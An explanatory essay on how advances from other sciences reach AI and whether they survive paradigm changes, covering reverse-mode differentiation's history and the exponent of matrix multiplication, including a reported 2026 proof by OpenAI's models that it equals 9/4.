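# How progress in mathematics, neuroscience, materials chemistry and electronics reaches AI, and whether it survives changes of computing paradigm

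## What passes from other sciences into AI, and what counts as a change of paradigm

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a branch of computer science, but much of what its builders use came from other fields. Calculus supplied the mathematics of training, physics and chemistry supplied the chips, and some network designs originated in research on brains and animals. Forecasters of AI tend to track fewer inputs. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists the usual three: more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Mathematics, neuroscience and chemistry feed into all three.

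If AI depends on advances in other fields, people who forecast AI may have to track those fields too. And if a different kind of computer or a different kind of AI took over, as some forecasts assume, part of what those fields supplied might no longer be useful. But forecasters need to track a field only where AI still needs something new from it. AI depends on calculus, for example, but forecasters don't need to follow progress in calculus, because the part that AI uses is over three hundred years old.

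*Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015), by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, lists studies that might be fairly cheap to do and would bear on forecasts. One would examine how much developments in neuroscience have mattered to progress in AI. "Our impression is that this influence has been minimal," the group wrote, but added that the impression might come from hindsight bias, the tendency to see a thing as obvious once one knows it. A January 2021 revision kept both statements. Another study would estimate how the inputs of mathematicians, scientists and engineers have changed, and compare this with estimates of how fast their fields move. The comparison would matter because a field can hold a steady pace by hiring ever more people, and will then slow down when the hiring stops.

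### The working parts of a neural network

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies each one by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result goes to the next layer. The weights, also called parameters, determine whether a network of a given shape can read handwriting or only produces noise.

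A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, which form a square table of numbers, or matrix. When the layer processes many examples together, their input values form a second matrix, and the layer multiplies the two. Each entry of the result comes from multiplying the numbers in a row of the first matrix by the matching numbers in a column of the second and adding the products. Most of the arithmetic in a modern network is matrix multiplication.

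Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network examples, compares the output with the wanted output, and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the error *E*. The gradient is the list of numbers saying how much *E* would change for a slight change in each weight. Training then moves every weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the error:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here ∂*E*/∂*w* is the gradient's entry for that weight, and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The program repeats this step many thousands or millions of times.

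The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, underlies today's large language models. It cuts text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. At every layer, it computes how much weight to give each of the other pieces that a piece can draw on, and mixes them in those proportions. Earlier language networks processed the pieces of a text one after another. The transformer processes them all at once during training, so the work again takes the form of large matrix multiplications.

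Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of notable models, measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or one multiplication. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two FLOP, so a layer with a million weights, each used once per input, takes about two million FLOP per input. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

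### The forms a transfer can take

A transfer is the use in AI of a result, method, component or skill first developed in another field or for another purpose. These are very different things, and there is reason to expect some to stay useful longer than others.

Both theorems and algorithms can pass into AI from mathematics. The chain rule, a theorem of calculus, gives the rate of change of one function nested inside another. A network with many layers is a series of nested functions, so the rule lets us compute its gradient. The downhill-step procedure above is an algorithm that the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1847 for astronomical calculations.

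A design principle is looser, since it gives engineers a general approach and leaves the details open. One example is curriculum learning, in which a network receives its training examples in order of difficulty. *What comes after transformers?* (2024), a survey of ideas in deep learning, traces it to shaping, in which an animal trainer rewards easy approximations to a trick before requiring the whole trick.

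Physical components and manufacturing processes also pass into AI. Bell Labs developed the transistor, a component, with the telephone network in mind. A manufacturing process can transfer even when no particular component does. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) describes 3-D chip stacking as a process that puts several chips on top of each other instead of side by side. The fast memory next to today's AI processors is stacked this way, and it first went on sale in 2015 in a graphics card for games.

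Human skill is the hardest form to trace. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, has training in empirical psychology, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts* notes. No patent or parts list records what he carried over from it. The economists Cimoli and Dosi (1995) discuss this sort of knowledge in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*. They argue that a firm often lags behind the best technique in its industry because it doesn't know how to carry it out, and that giving it all the blueprints might not close the gap. They compare this to cooking, where cooks from different countries given identical recipes will still make different dinners, in ways most eaters would agree on.

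One would guess that the more physical or personal a transfer is, the less likely it is to last. A theorem stays true on any machine, but a component may be useless outside the machine it was made for, and a skill can disappear when the people who have it retire or change jobs. This guess still has to be checked against cases. A theorem can also stay true after people no longer have any use for it, which complicates the comparison.

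### Two senses of "paradigm"

For Cimoli and Dosi, a technological paradigm has three parts: a body of knowledge, some of it tacit; practitioners' shared ideas about how to do things and how to improve them; and a basic artefact, such as the airliner, which engineers modify step by step. Learning within a paradigm is local and cumulative, because people search near the techniques they already use and build on what they did last. A change of paradigm threatens earlier investments because the accumulated know-how is closely tied to the old artefact.

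In AI, "paradigm" has two meanings that people often confuse. A hardware paradigm is the dominant physical way of computing, such as vacuum tubes, digital silicon processors or graphics processors. An AI paradigm is the dominant approach to building AI, such as hand-written rules, convolutional networks (image-recognition networks that scan a picture with small repeated detectors) or transformers.

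Computing hardware can change while the approach to AI stays the same, and the approach can change while the hardware stays the same. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used the ordinary processors of the day to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits. In 2012 a group in Toronto trained a much larger one on two graphics cards and beat every rival method at labelling photographs. The approach was recognisably the same, but the hardware had changed. The transformer, introduced in 2017, was a new approach on existing hardware. It was trained on graphics processors, which already ran the language networks it went on to displace.

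Forecasters have reason to treat changes in AI methods and changes in hardware separately. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, proposed that any model of AI progress should treat hardware as a separate variable with its own uncertainty, and described how it interacts with software. Faster hardware lets an existing algorithm handle bigger networks and more data, and software that splits work across many machines makes more hardware usable. An improvement in either one reduces the time needed to reach a given level of performance. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Hardware and software can therefore be modeled as separate variables, but they still affect each other. A research idea can win because it suits the available chips, an effect known as the hardware lottery. Sevilla (2024), in *Some open questions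 of AI forecasting*, also separates the two, asking how likely an AI paradigm shift is in the next decade and, as a different question, what might succeed CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips.

Which advances remain useful depends on the kind of change. A new type of chip that still multiplies matrices would leave the mathematics of training unaffected but might make much of the chemistry behind current chips obsolete. A new approach to AI that needed no gradients would leave that chemistry unaffected but might make much of the mathematics of training obsolete.

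### Four questions for every case

For each advance, we ask what passed into AI, how long it took to get there, how much later or worse AI would have been without it, and what was left after the next change of paradigm.

The largest precedent for asking such questions is a US military study, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969). Teams of specialists took twenty recent weapon systems and other major pieces of equipment, looked for science and technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked, and traced each novelty back to the work it came from. They documented 710 of these "events", each a new idea together with the work that tested it. Their experience bears on all four questions.

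The teams found that turning science into technology, and putting technology to use, relied heavily on personal contact. Written records and citation counts will therefore miss some transfers.

Basic research aimed at a specific assigned problem reached a weapon system about nine years after the idea, while some basic research with no such aim took twenty years or more. These figures are a rough guide for AI, but forecasts also depend on the cause of the delay. A result may go unused because nobody in the other field has read it, which better communication can remedy, or because it needs hardware that doesn't exist yet.

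A science's counterfactual contribution to AI is hard to measure. Project HINDSIGHT tried to build an index of the return on research spending and failed, partly because the gains could not be added up separately. A good system came from combining many advances, each of them modest alone. AI has the same problem. Modern AI needs both transistors and the chain rule, so each seems to deserve all the credit. But the fact that AI needed an advance doesn't show how much it contributed. That depends on how soon somebody would have found it again or found a substitute. When several people discover the same thing independently, it suggests that losing any one of their discoveries would have made little difference.

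An advance survives a change of paradigm if it is still in use afterwards, or if it has fallen out of use but would still be useful to anyone who picked it up again. In 2024, Sevilla listed among the field's open questions how lasting and transferable the most important innovations in AI are.

### "Inspired by", and the trouble with successes

Many claims of transfer from neuroscience to AI rest on the phrase "inspired by". *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a call for a large-scale research effort joining the two fields, states that convolutional networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) "were inspired by neuroscience". *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (2020) reviews a similar history and concludes that neuroscience's impact on AI was enormous. AI Impacts thought it was minimal. Both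 sides know the same history, so they must disagree about how much inspiration matters.

Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, gives reasons to rate the brain's influence on AI as low. Nobody can copy a brain in full detail, so inspiration is always loose, and if it is loose enough, calling a system brain-inspired means nothing. An engineer also has to decide which details to copy, and Gershman holds that this is impossible without already having a theory of the computation. He also points to the work of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, founders of modern reinforcement learning, who wrote about animal conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990, from largely the same experimental data. Their best-known algorithm appears only in the later work. Gershman argues that if the data had been a strong source of the algorithm, one would expect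 to find it in 1981. It was their understanding of the engineering problem that had changed in between. Gershman studies the brain himself, at Harvard, so he is arguing against the importance of his own field, which gives his view some added credibility.

A similarity between a neural network and a brain does not prove that neuroscience influenced AI, because the influence can run the other way. Neuroscientists took information theory from communications engineering and Fourier analysis from mathematics, then used both to describe neurons. Networks and brains may also be similar because they solve the same problem, without either having influenced the other. Blake Richards, writing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), compares brains and computers to birds and aeroplanes, which both have to deal with lift and friction.

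Loose inspiration may still be valuable. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) points out that the space of possible designs is vast and very few of them are likely to work, while the brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. If so, even a vague hint about where to look could save years. Hindsight bias hides this kind of help, so AI Impacts was right to distrust its own impression. Once everyone builds networks from layers of simple units, it is hard to imagine people not thinking of it.

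Selection bias, by contrast, makes other sciences look like more reliable sources of ideas for AI than they have been, because anyone who traces the ancestry of today's successful systems finds only the borrowings that worked. For example, the brain is full of feedback loops, in which a neuron sends a response back to the source of its signal. *What comes after transformers?* reports numerous attempts to use this idea in neural networks, with limited success overall. A family tree of current AI would leave out most of those attempts, but the failures need to be counted when estimating how useful the next finding about the brain will be to AI.

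The choice of starting date can bias the answer just as badly. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering counted only contributions made after the Second World War, and classed about nine in ten of them as technology and fewer than one in ten as science. In its report, the Office warned against reading this as a verdict on science in general, and doubted that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. The US National Science Foundation then paid for a rival study, TRACES, which had no such cut-off and classed about 70 percent of the contributions it counted as research done with no application in view. TRACES also chose different inventions, novelties such as the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, so the dates can't explain the whole gap. But a study that goes back only twenty years will mostly find contributions from engineers, and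 the mathematics AI draws on is much older than that.

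## Reverse-mode differentiation: the mathematics behind training

The chain rule defines the gradient that every training step needs, but computing it carelessly would take far too long for a large network. AI researchers use backpropagation, which mathematicians call the reverse mode of automatic differentiation. Automatic differentiation is a family of techniques in which a program computes the derivatives of a calculation while carrying it out. Engineers and numerical analysts found the reverse mode several times, mostly without knowing about one another, before anyone trained a neural network with it.

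### The method on a network with two weights

Take a network with one input *x* and two weights in a row. It multiplies *x* by *w*₁, multiplies the result by *w*₂, and should output *y*. The error, which AI researchers also call the loss, is the squared difference:

*E* = (*w*₂ · *w*₁ · *x* − *y*)²

Let *x* = 2, *w*₁ = 3, *w*₂ = 0.5 and *y* = 1. In the forward pass, the program carries out one operation at a time and keeps each result:

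- *h* = *w*₁ · *x* = 6
- *p* = *w*₂ · *h* = 3
- *d* = *p* − *y* = 2
- *E* = *d*² = 4

The backward pass goes through the same operations in the opposite order. At each one, the program computes how fast *E* changes with the quantities that went into it:

- Squaring: ∂*E*/∂*d* = 2*d* = 4
- Subtraction: *d* rises one for one with *p*, so ∂*E*/∂*p* = 4
- Second multiplication: ∂*E*/∂*w*₂ = 4 · *h* = 24, and ∂*E*/∂*h* = 4 · *w*₂ = 2
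- First multiplication: ∂*E*/∂*w*₁ = 2 · *x* = 4

So the derivatives are 24 for *w*₂ and 4 for *w*₁. We can check the first by raising *w*₂ from 0.5 to 0.501. The error rises from 4 to about 4.024, an increase about 24 times the change in *w*₂. A training step with η = 0.01 moves *w*₂ from 0.5 to 0.26 and *w*₁ to 2.96, reducing the error from 4 to about 0.29.

The program computed ∂*E*/∂*p* once and used it for both weights. In a deep network, it reuses derivatives this way at every layer. Once the program has computed how the error depends on a layer's outputs, it can work out the derivatives for all the earlier weights without going back through the later layers. If a value feeds into several later operations, the program adds up each operation's contribution to the derivative.

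### What the gradient costs

The obvious alternative to reverse mode is finite differences, which changes one weight slightly, runs the network again and measures how much the error changed. This takes one extra run per weight and is imprecise because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes a second alternative, forward mode, which computes derivatives alongside the values from input to output. Forward mode is exact, but it also needs one pass per weight. Reverse mode needs one pass per output, and training requires the derivatives of only one output, the error.

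The mathematician Andreas Griewank calls the result the cheap gradient principle. For a function *f* with a single output, Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, writes it as

OPS(∇*f*) ≤ ω · OPS(*f*)

where OPS counts arithmetic operations, ∇*f* is the gradient, and ω is a small constant that doesn't depend on the number of variables. The two-weight example shows why. The forward multiplication *w*₂ · *h* led to two multiplications in the backward pass, 4 · *h* and 4 · *w*₂, which makes three in all. For functions built from additions and multiplications, ω is exactly 3 if one counts only the multiplications. For functions in general, Baydin and colleagues put the constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. They also timed the methods on a formula from the physics of fluids with 50 variables. Reverse mode took 1.96 times as long as the formula itself,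 forward mode 7.7 times, and finite differences 28.6 times.

The gap between reverse mode and finite differences widens with every added weight. A network with a billion weights, each used once per input, needs about 2 billion operations for a forward pass. Reverse mode computes the whole gradient in about 6 billion, while finite differences would need about 2 × 10¹⁸, some 300 million times as many. If a forward pass took a thousandth of a second, reverse mode would take about three thousandths and finite differences eleven and a half days. Training needs a new gradient at every step, so nobody could train such a network by following its gradient without reverse mode or a method that needs similarly few operations.

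Reverse-mode differentiation can take *m* times as much computation for *m* separate outputs as for one, so it matters that training combines all the errors into one number. The method also uses a lot of memory, because the backward pass uses the forward results in reverse order, and the simplest version stores them all. Programmers can reduce memory use by checkpointing, which means storing only some of the results and recomputing the others when the backward pass reaches them.

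### From Leibniz to the 1986 paper

The chain rule appears in a manuscript Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote in November 1676. *Backstory of backpropagation*, a history that draws on interviews with the participants, points out that the worked example contains a sign error. The next step came 284 years later, though for most of that time nobody had calculations long enough to need it.

In 1960 the aerospace engineer Henry Kelley published a gradient method for choosing the best flight path, and Arthur Bryson developed a similar one soon after. This is a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a system over time. A pilot's choices in the first minute affect everything afterwards, so the engineers started from the end of the flight and worked backwards, computing how sensitive the final result was to the state of the craft at each earlier moment. Stuart Dreyfus derived the formulas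 directly from the chain rule in 1962. In *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, Dreyfus (1990) showed that training a neural network is a standard control problem once one joins all the training examples into a single large network, and concluded that neural-network researchers had rediscovered Kelley's and Bryson's formulas.

Ten years after Kelley, a student in Helsinki named Seppo Linnainmaa arrived at the same procedure for a different purpose. Computers round off every result, and he wanted to know how much each small rounding error would alter the final answer, which is what a gradient measures. His master's thesis of 1970 was in Finnish. Linnainmaa (1976), in *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error*, gave the procedure in English, as an algorithm that reads a saved record of the calculation in reverse. It stored five numbers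 per operation. In a test on a Burroughs mainframe, evaluating a polynomial took about 20 times as long with the analysis as without it, and he judged the storage too large for routine use. The article's references are all to numerical analysis and none to control theory, so this looks like a reinvention. Linnainmaa did not present it as an efficient way to compute gradients, and Griewank reports that it met little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s.

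The social scientist Paul Werbos had the idea around 1971 and used it in his 1974 Harvard thesis, four years after Linnainmaa's. By his own account, he reached it by turning Freud's notion of psychic energy into equations. His committee did not like this, and he ended up applying the method to a forecast of nationalism. He may have drawn on control theory, since he had studied some of it and Yu-Chi Ho, who wrote a well-known control textbook with Bryson, sat on his committee. Baydin and colleagues describe the thesis as a more formal version of what control theorists already understood. But Werbos recalled that Ho doubted the idea would work, which suggests that Ho did not simply pass the method on to him. Werbos first described a use in neural networks in 1981, the earliest such description that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, knew of when he wrote *Deep Learning in Neural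 Networks* (2014).

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered the method in 1982 while trying to extend an older learning rule from a single layer of weights to several. He showed it to Geoffrey Hinton, who told him it wouldn't work and spent more than a year on a rival method. When Hinton returned to Rumelhart's method, his students refused to program it, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method famous, 12 years after Werbos's thesis and 26 after Kelley's paper. By then, David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants.

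The 1986 paper also gave evidence of what the method could do in a network, which earlier accounts lacked. In one experiment the network learned family relationships, such as who is whose aunt, among 24 people in two family trees with the same structure. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. Its hidden units (those between input and output) had come to represent nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the input gave each person only as a separate unit. Hinton claims credit for this demonstration, not for the algorithm. In a 2020 statement reported by Synced (2020), he wrote that Rumelhart invented backpropagation independently, "long after people in other fields had invented it", and that he and his co-authors had failed to cite those people because they didn't know the history.

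Neural-network researchers borrowed the chain rule but mostly reinvented the algorithm. The later transfer of software is better documented. In 1980 Bernt Speelpenning wrote the first program that automatically generated reverse-mode derivatives from ordinary code. Such programs mainly save labour. Some neural-network software offered automatic differentiation as early as 1988, but for decades many AI researchers still worked out derivatives by hand for each new model, which was slow and easy to get wrong. Baydin and colleagues found that the fields of AI and automatic differentiation had been largely unaware of each other until shortly before they wrote, and that general-purpose tools were only then entering AI through programming frameworks such as PyTorch. This was about 35 years after Speelpenning's program.

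### New machines and new kinds of network

Backpropagation has remained in use through several changes of both hardware and AI paradigm. In the 1980s, Terrence Sejnowski used it on ordinary computers to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that read text aloud. Mitchell (1997) lists recognizing handwritten characters, spoken words and faces among its early successes. The Toronto group used it to train their 2012 network on graphics cards, and today's language models are trained with it on chips built for AI.

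The networks changed just as much. Besides convolutional networks, the method trains recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs at the next step. Rumelhart and colleagues had already shown that a recurrent network run for three steps is equivalent to a three-layer network with the same weights in every layer. A program can therefore unroll the network into layers, save the outputs at every step, and run the backward pass as usual. Transformers needed no new theory of differentiation, because they combine operations whose derivatives were already known, such as matrix multiplication, addition, exponentials and division.

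The method is portable because it works one operation at a time. A programmer needs a derivative rule for each basic operation, and the chain rule combines these rules, whatever the overall design. The method can handle loops and branches because it differentiates only the operations that the program actually carried out. It also suits new hardware, because the backward step for a matrix multiplication is two more matrix multiplications. A chip that runs a network quickly can therefore usually train it quickly too.

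Backpropagation requires knowing which function each operation computes. This is nearly always known on a digital chip, but some analog and brain-inspired devices behave in ways their makers can't describe exactly, so backpropagation is poorly suited to them. The operations must also have usable derivatives. A unit that outputs 0 below some threshold and 1 above it has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope, so no information about the error gets back through it. Isolated kinks are less of a problem. The common function that turns negative sums into zero has one at zero, and programmers choose a slope for that point. Finally, backpropagation needs memory to store the intermediate values, or time to recompute them.

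In the 1990s, support vector machines did better than backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits, a task that had been a showpiece for the method. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), machine-learning researchers lost interest in backpropagation while psychologists went on using it. Researchers could still return to it when conditions changed, so its popularity in 2000 was a very poor guide to its prospects.

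### Would AI have found it anyway?

Someone else would almost certainly have discovered reverse mode. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) calls automatic differentiation "perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature". Besides the people above, Griewank credits a chemical engineer who used reverse mode around 1965. Griewank himself rediscovered it in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as much work as the function itself. Without the 1986 paper, the algorithm might have gained attention in AI a few years later, but it would hardly have been lost, since Werbos, Parker and LeCun were all working on it by 1985. Losing Linnainmaa's thesis would probably have made no difference to AI, because the people who made backpropagation popular had never heard of it.

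The delay is harder to explain, and the speed and cost of computers can't fully account for it. Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, said in 1991 that the computers of 1970 had perhaps been too slow and expensive. Schmidhuber, in remarks published by Serious Science, estimates that computers of the 1980s were 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. But one of the 1986 demonstrations, a network that learned to detect whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical, had 14 connections and made 1,425 passes through 64 patterns, which took roughly ten million arithmetic operations. A large mainframe of the mid-1960s could do perhaps 100,000 a second and would have finished in a few minutes.

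Preconceptions about neurons probably did more to prevent an early demonstration. Biologists described a neuron as either firing or not firing, so the pioneers built networks from 0-or-1 units, which backpropagation can't train. Bernard Widrow, who spent years trying to train two layers of them in the 1960s, later said that his group would have given their eye teeth for the method. When Werbos proposed smooth units to Minsky in the early 1970s, Minsky replied that nobody would believe two non-biologists over the biologists. A finding from neuroscience, taken too literally, seems to have held AI back. This explanation is also incomplete, because Frank Rosenblatt, the best-known builder of early networks, covered smooth units in his 1962 book but didn't use gradient descent. *backstory of backpropagation* lists bad luck first among its guesses at the cause.

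Researchers also expected training to get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights that every small change makes worse although much better settings exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues found in experiments that this rarely did serious harm, and that adding a few more connections than the task needed usually let training avoid the problem. The finding became easier to make as researchers became able to try larger networks.

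If Widrow had read Kelley in 1960 and given up his 0-or-1 units, AI researchers might have shown about twenty years sooner that reverse-mode differentiation could train neural networks. Useful image recognition and language models would not have come that much sooner, because they also needed faster processors and much more data, which were still lacking in 1986.

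## Matrix mathematics: faster multiplication and older numerical methods

Hardly any of the research on faster matrix multiplication has reached the programs that train neural networks, even though most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Mathematicians have been improving on the ordinary method since 1969, and in November 2026 OpenAI's models proved exactly how far the improvement can go. Two less famous pieces of matrix mathematics, both more than fifty years old, have been used to train some of the largest language models.

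### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The ordinary method multiplies two 2×2 matrices *A* and *B* with eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries of the result *C*. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- *M*₁ = (*A*₁₁ + *A*₂₂)(*B*₁₁ + *B*₂₂)
- *M*₂ = (*A*₂₁ + *A*₂₂) *B*₁₁
- *M*₃ = *A*₁₁ (*B*₁₂ − *B*₂₂)
- *M*₄ = *A*₂₂ (*B*₂₁ − *B*₁₁)
- *M*₅ = (*A*₁₁ + *A*₁₂) *B*₂₂
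- *M*₆ = (*A*₂₁ − *A*₁₁)(*B*₁₁ + *B*₁₂)
- *M*₇ = (*A*₁₂ − *A*₂₂)(*B*₂₁ + *B*₂₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the result:

- *C*₁₁ = *M*₁ + *M*₄ − *M*₅ + *M*₇
- *C*₁₂ = *M*₃ + *M*₅
- *C*₂₁ = *M*₂ + *M*₄
- *C*₂₂ = *M*₁ − *M*₂ + *M*₃ + *M*₆

In *C*₁₂, for example, *M*₃ contributes −*A*₁₁*B*₂₂ and *M*₅ contributes +*A*₁₁*B*₂₂. These terms cancel, leaving *A*₁₁*B*₁₂ + *A*₁₂*B*₂₂, as in the ordinary method.

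The scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method needs four, so it isn't worth using when the entries are single numbers. But it never changes the order of the factors in a product, so it still works when each entry is itself a large matrix, or block. Multiplying two large blocks takes far more arithmetic than adding them, so saving one multiplication in eight outweighs the extra additions. A program can apply the scheme again to each of the seven block products, and again within those. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten levels of this take 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 282 million, compared with 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, for the ordinary method.

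For *n*×*n* matrices, the count grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, which *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) rounds up to 2.808. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest such power that any method can get arbitrarily close to as *n* grows. Strassen showed that ω is below 3. It can't be below 2, because a program has to produce all *n*² entries of the result.

### From 2.81 to exactly 9/4

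Shmuel Winograd proved two years later that multiplying 2×2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications, so further progress needed different building blocks. Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.48 in 1986 with his laser method, and in 1987 Winograd and Don Coppersmith added a construction that almost everyone has built on since. Later gains were tiny. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* describes a step from 2.3728596 to about 2.371866 as the biggest since 2010. François Le Gall and two collaborators had already proved in 2015 that the laser method, used with the 1987 construction, could never get below 2.3078. In August 2026 a team lowered the bound to 2.371177 using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and an automatic test keeps the good ones.

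OpenAI's models left that approach and started from polynomials. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) dates a manuscript with the bound ω < 2.258 to 24 September 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released the proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

Polynomials help because we can find their product with few multiplications. If one polynomial has *a* coefficients and another has *b*, multiplying every coefficient of one by every coefficient of the other takes *ab* multiplications. But the product has only *a* + *b* − 1 coefficients, so we can evaluate both polynomials at that many points, multiply the two values at each point, and work out the product from the results. The remaining problem is to use this method to reduce the number of multiplications needed for matrices.

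Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives the clearest version of the trick. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial *A* by each of *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*₍c+1₎. Instead of multiplying *A* by each, we multiply it by the *c* differences *P*ⱼ − *zP*ⱼ₊₁, where the factor *z* shifts every coefficient by one place. Shifting the results by suitable amounts and adding them makes nearly everything cancel:

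(*AP*₁ − *zAP*₂) + (*zAP*₂ − *z*²*AP*₃) + … = *AP*₁ − *zᶜAP*₍c+1₎

If *c* is large enough, the two remaining products occupy separate places, so we can read off *AP*₁ and recover the others one after another. This gives *c* + 1 products for *c* multiplications, but no net gain yet, because each difference is one coefficient longer than the polynomials we started with. The gain comes from the empty places between *AP*₁ and *zᶜAP*₍c+1₎, which have room for part of one more product. By repeating the trick in many variables and exchanging the roles of the inputs and outputs, Pass gets methods for matrices with any exponent above

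(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

At *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, slightly below the best result of the laser method. At *c* = 100 it is 2.261, and as *c* grows it approaches 9/4.

Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. That left open whether an entirely different method could, and many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. The best lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5*n*², exceeded *n*² only by a constant factor, so they did not rule out an exponent of 2.

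On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. In Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he calls the existence of any such lower bound an even bigger shock than the value itself.

Zhou explains the number 9/4 geometrically. Matrix multiplication involves three matrices (two inputs and the output), and each pair shares one index that runs from 1 to *n*. Place the three matrices at the tips of a tripod whose legs have length 1. Any two tips are 2 apart, measured along the legs, so the three distances add up to 6. OpenAI's models constructed a measure that assigns a value of 6 · log *n* to the matrix product and (8/3) · log *r* to *r* separate multiplications. A computation's value can't exceed that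 of another computation used to carry it out, so *r* multiplications suffice only if (8/3) · log *r* is at least 6 · log *n*. The exponent is therefore at least 6 ÷ (8/3), which is 9/4.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. Deriving this shrinking from the tripod picture takes up most of the manuscript's 111 pages.

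### Who has checked it

Human mathematicians re-proved the upper bound within weeks. OpenAI had stated it for complex numbers and shown that fast algorithms exist without writing one down. Pass constructed an explicit algorithm for whole numbers, and Amir Shpilka gave another in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). Amanov and colleagues extended the result to every field, meaning any number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, by Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), proves the same extension more simply. Baitian Li's *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) outlines how to extend the bound to the integers, which aren't a field. On 7 October, the day after OpenAI's release, Sela Navot had a version in Lean, a program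 that checks every step of a formal proof.

OpenAI supplied a Lean proof that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. In early December, Go Check Yourself rebuilt all 257,771 lines of the proof, and two independent checking programs accepted the result (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

The Lean proof covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply. OpenAI's manuscript also covers algorithms that divide, but Strassen proved in 1973 that division can't change the exponent over infinite fields. The Lean proof leaves out the manuscript's second result, that for every *n*, multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even without counting additions.

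### Why training programs still use the ordinary method

At *n* = 10,000, the ordinary method takes *n*³ = 10¹² multiplications, while *n*^2.25 is 10⁹, smaller by a factor of 1,000. However, the exponent describes only how the work grows. The true count is *n*^2.25 times some constant, and a constant above 1,000 cancels the whole gain at this size. Pass calls his own algorithm's constants enormous and describes it as "galactic", the field's word for methods that would be faster only on impossibly large inputs. If the constant were a billion, *n* would have to exceed 10¹² before the method was faster, and a matrix of that size has 10²⁴ entries, more than all the world's computers could store. By comparison, the weight matrices of GPT-3 are mostly 12,288 on their shorter side.

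The earlier records were no more practical. Renfei Zhou, who helped set several of them, told Quanta Magazine that researchers analyse the laser method but never run it on a computer.

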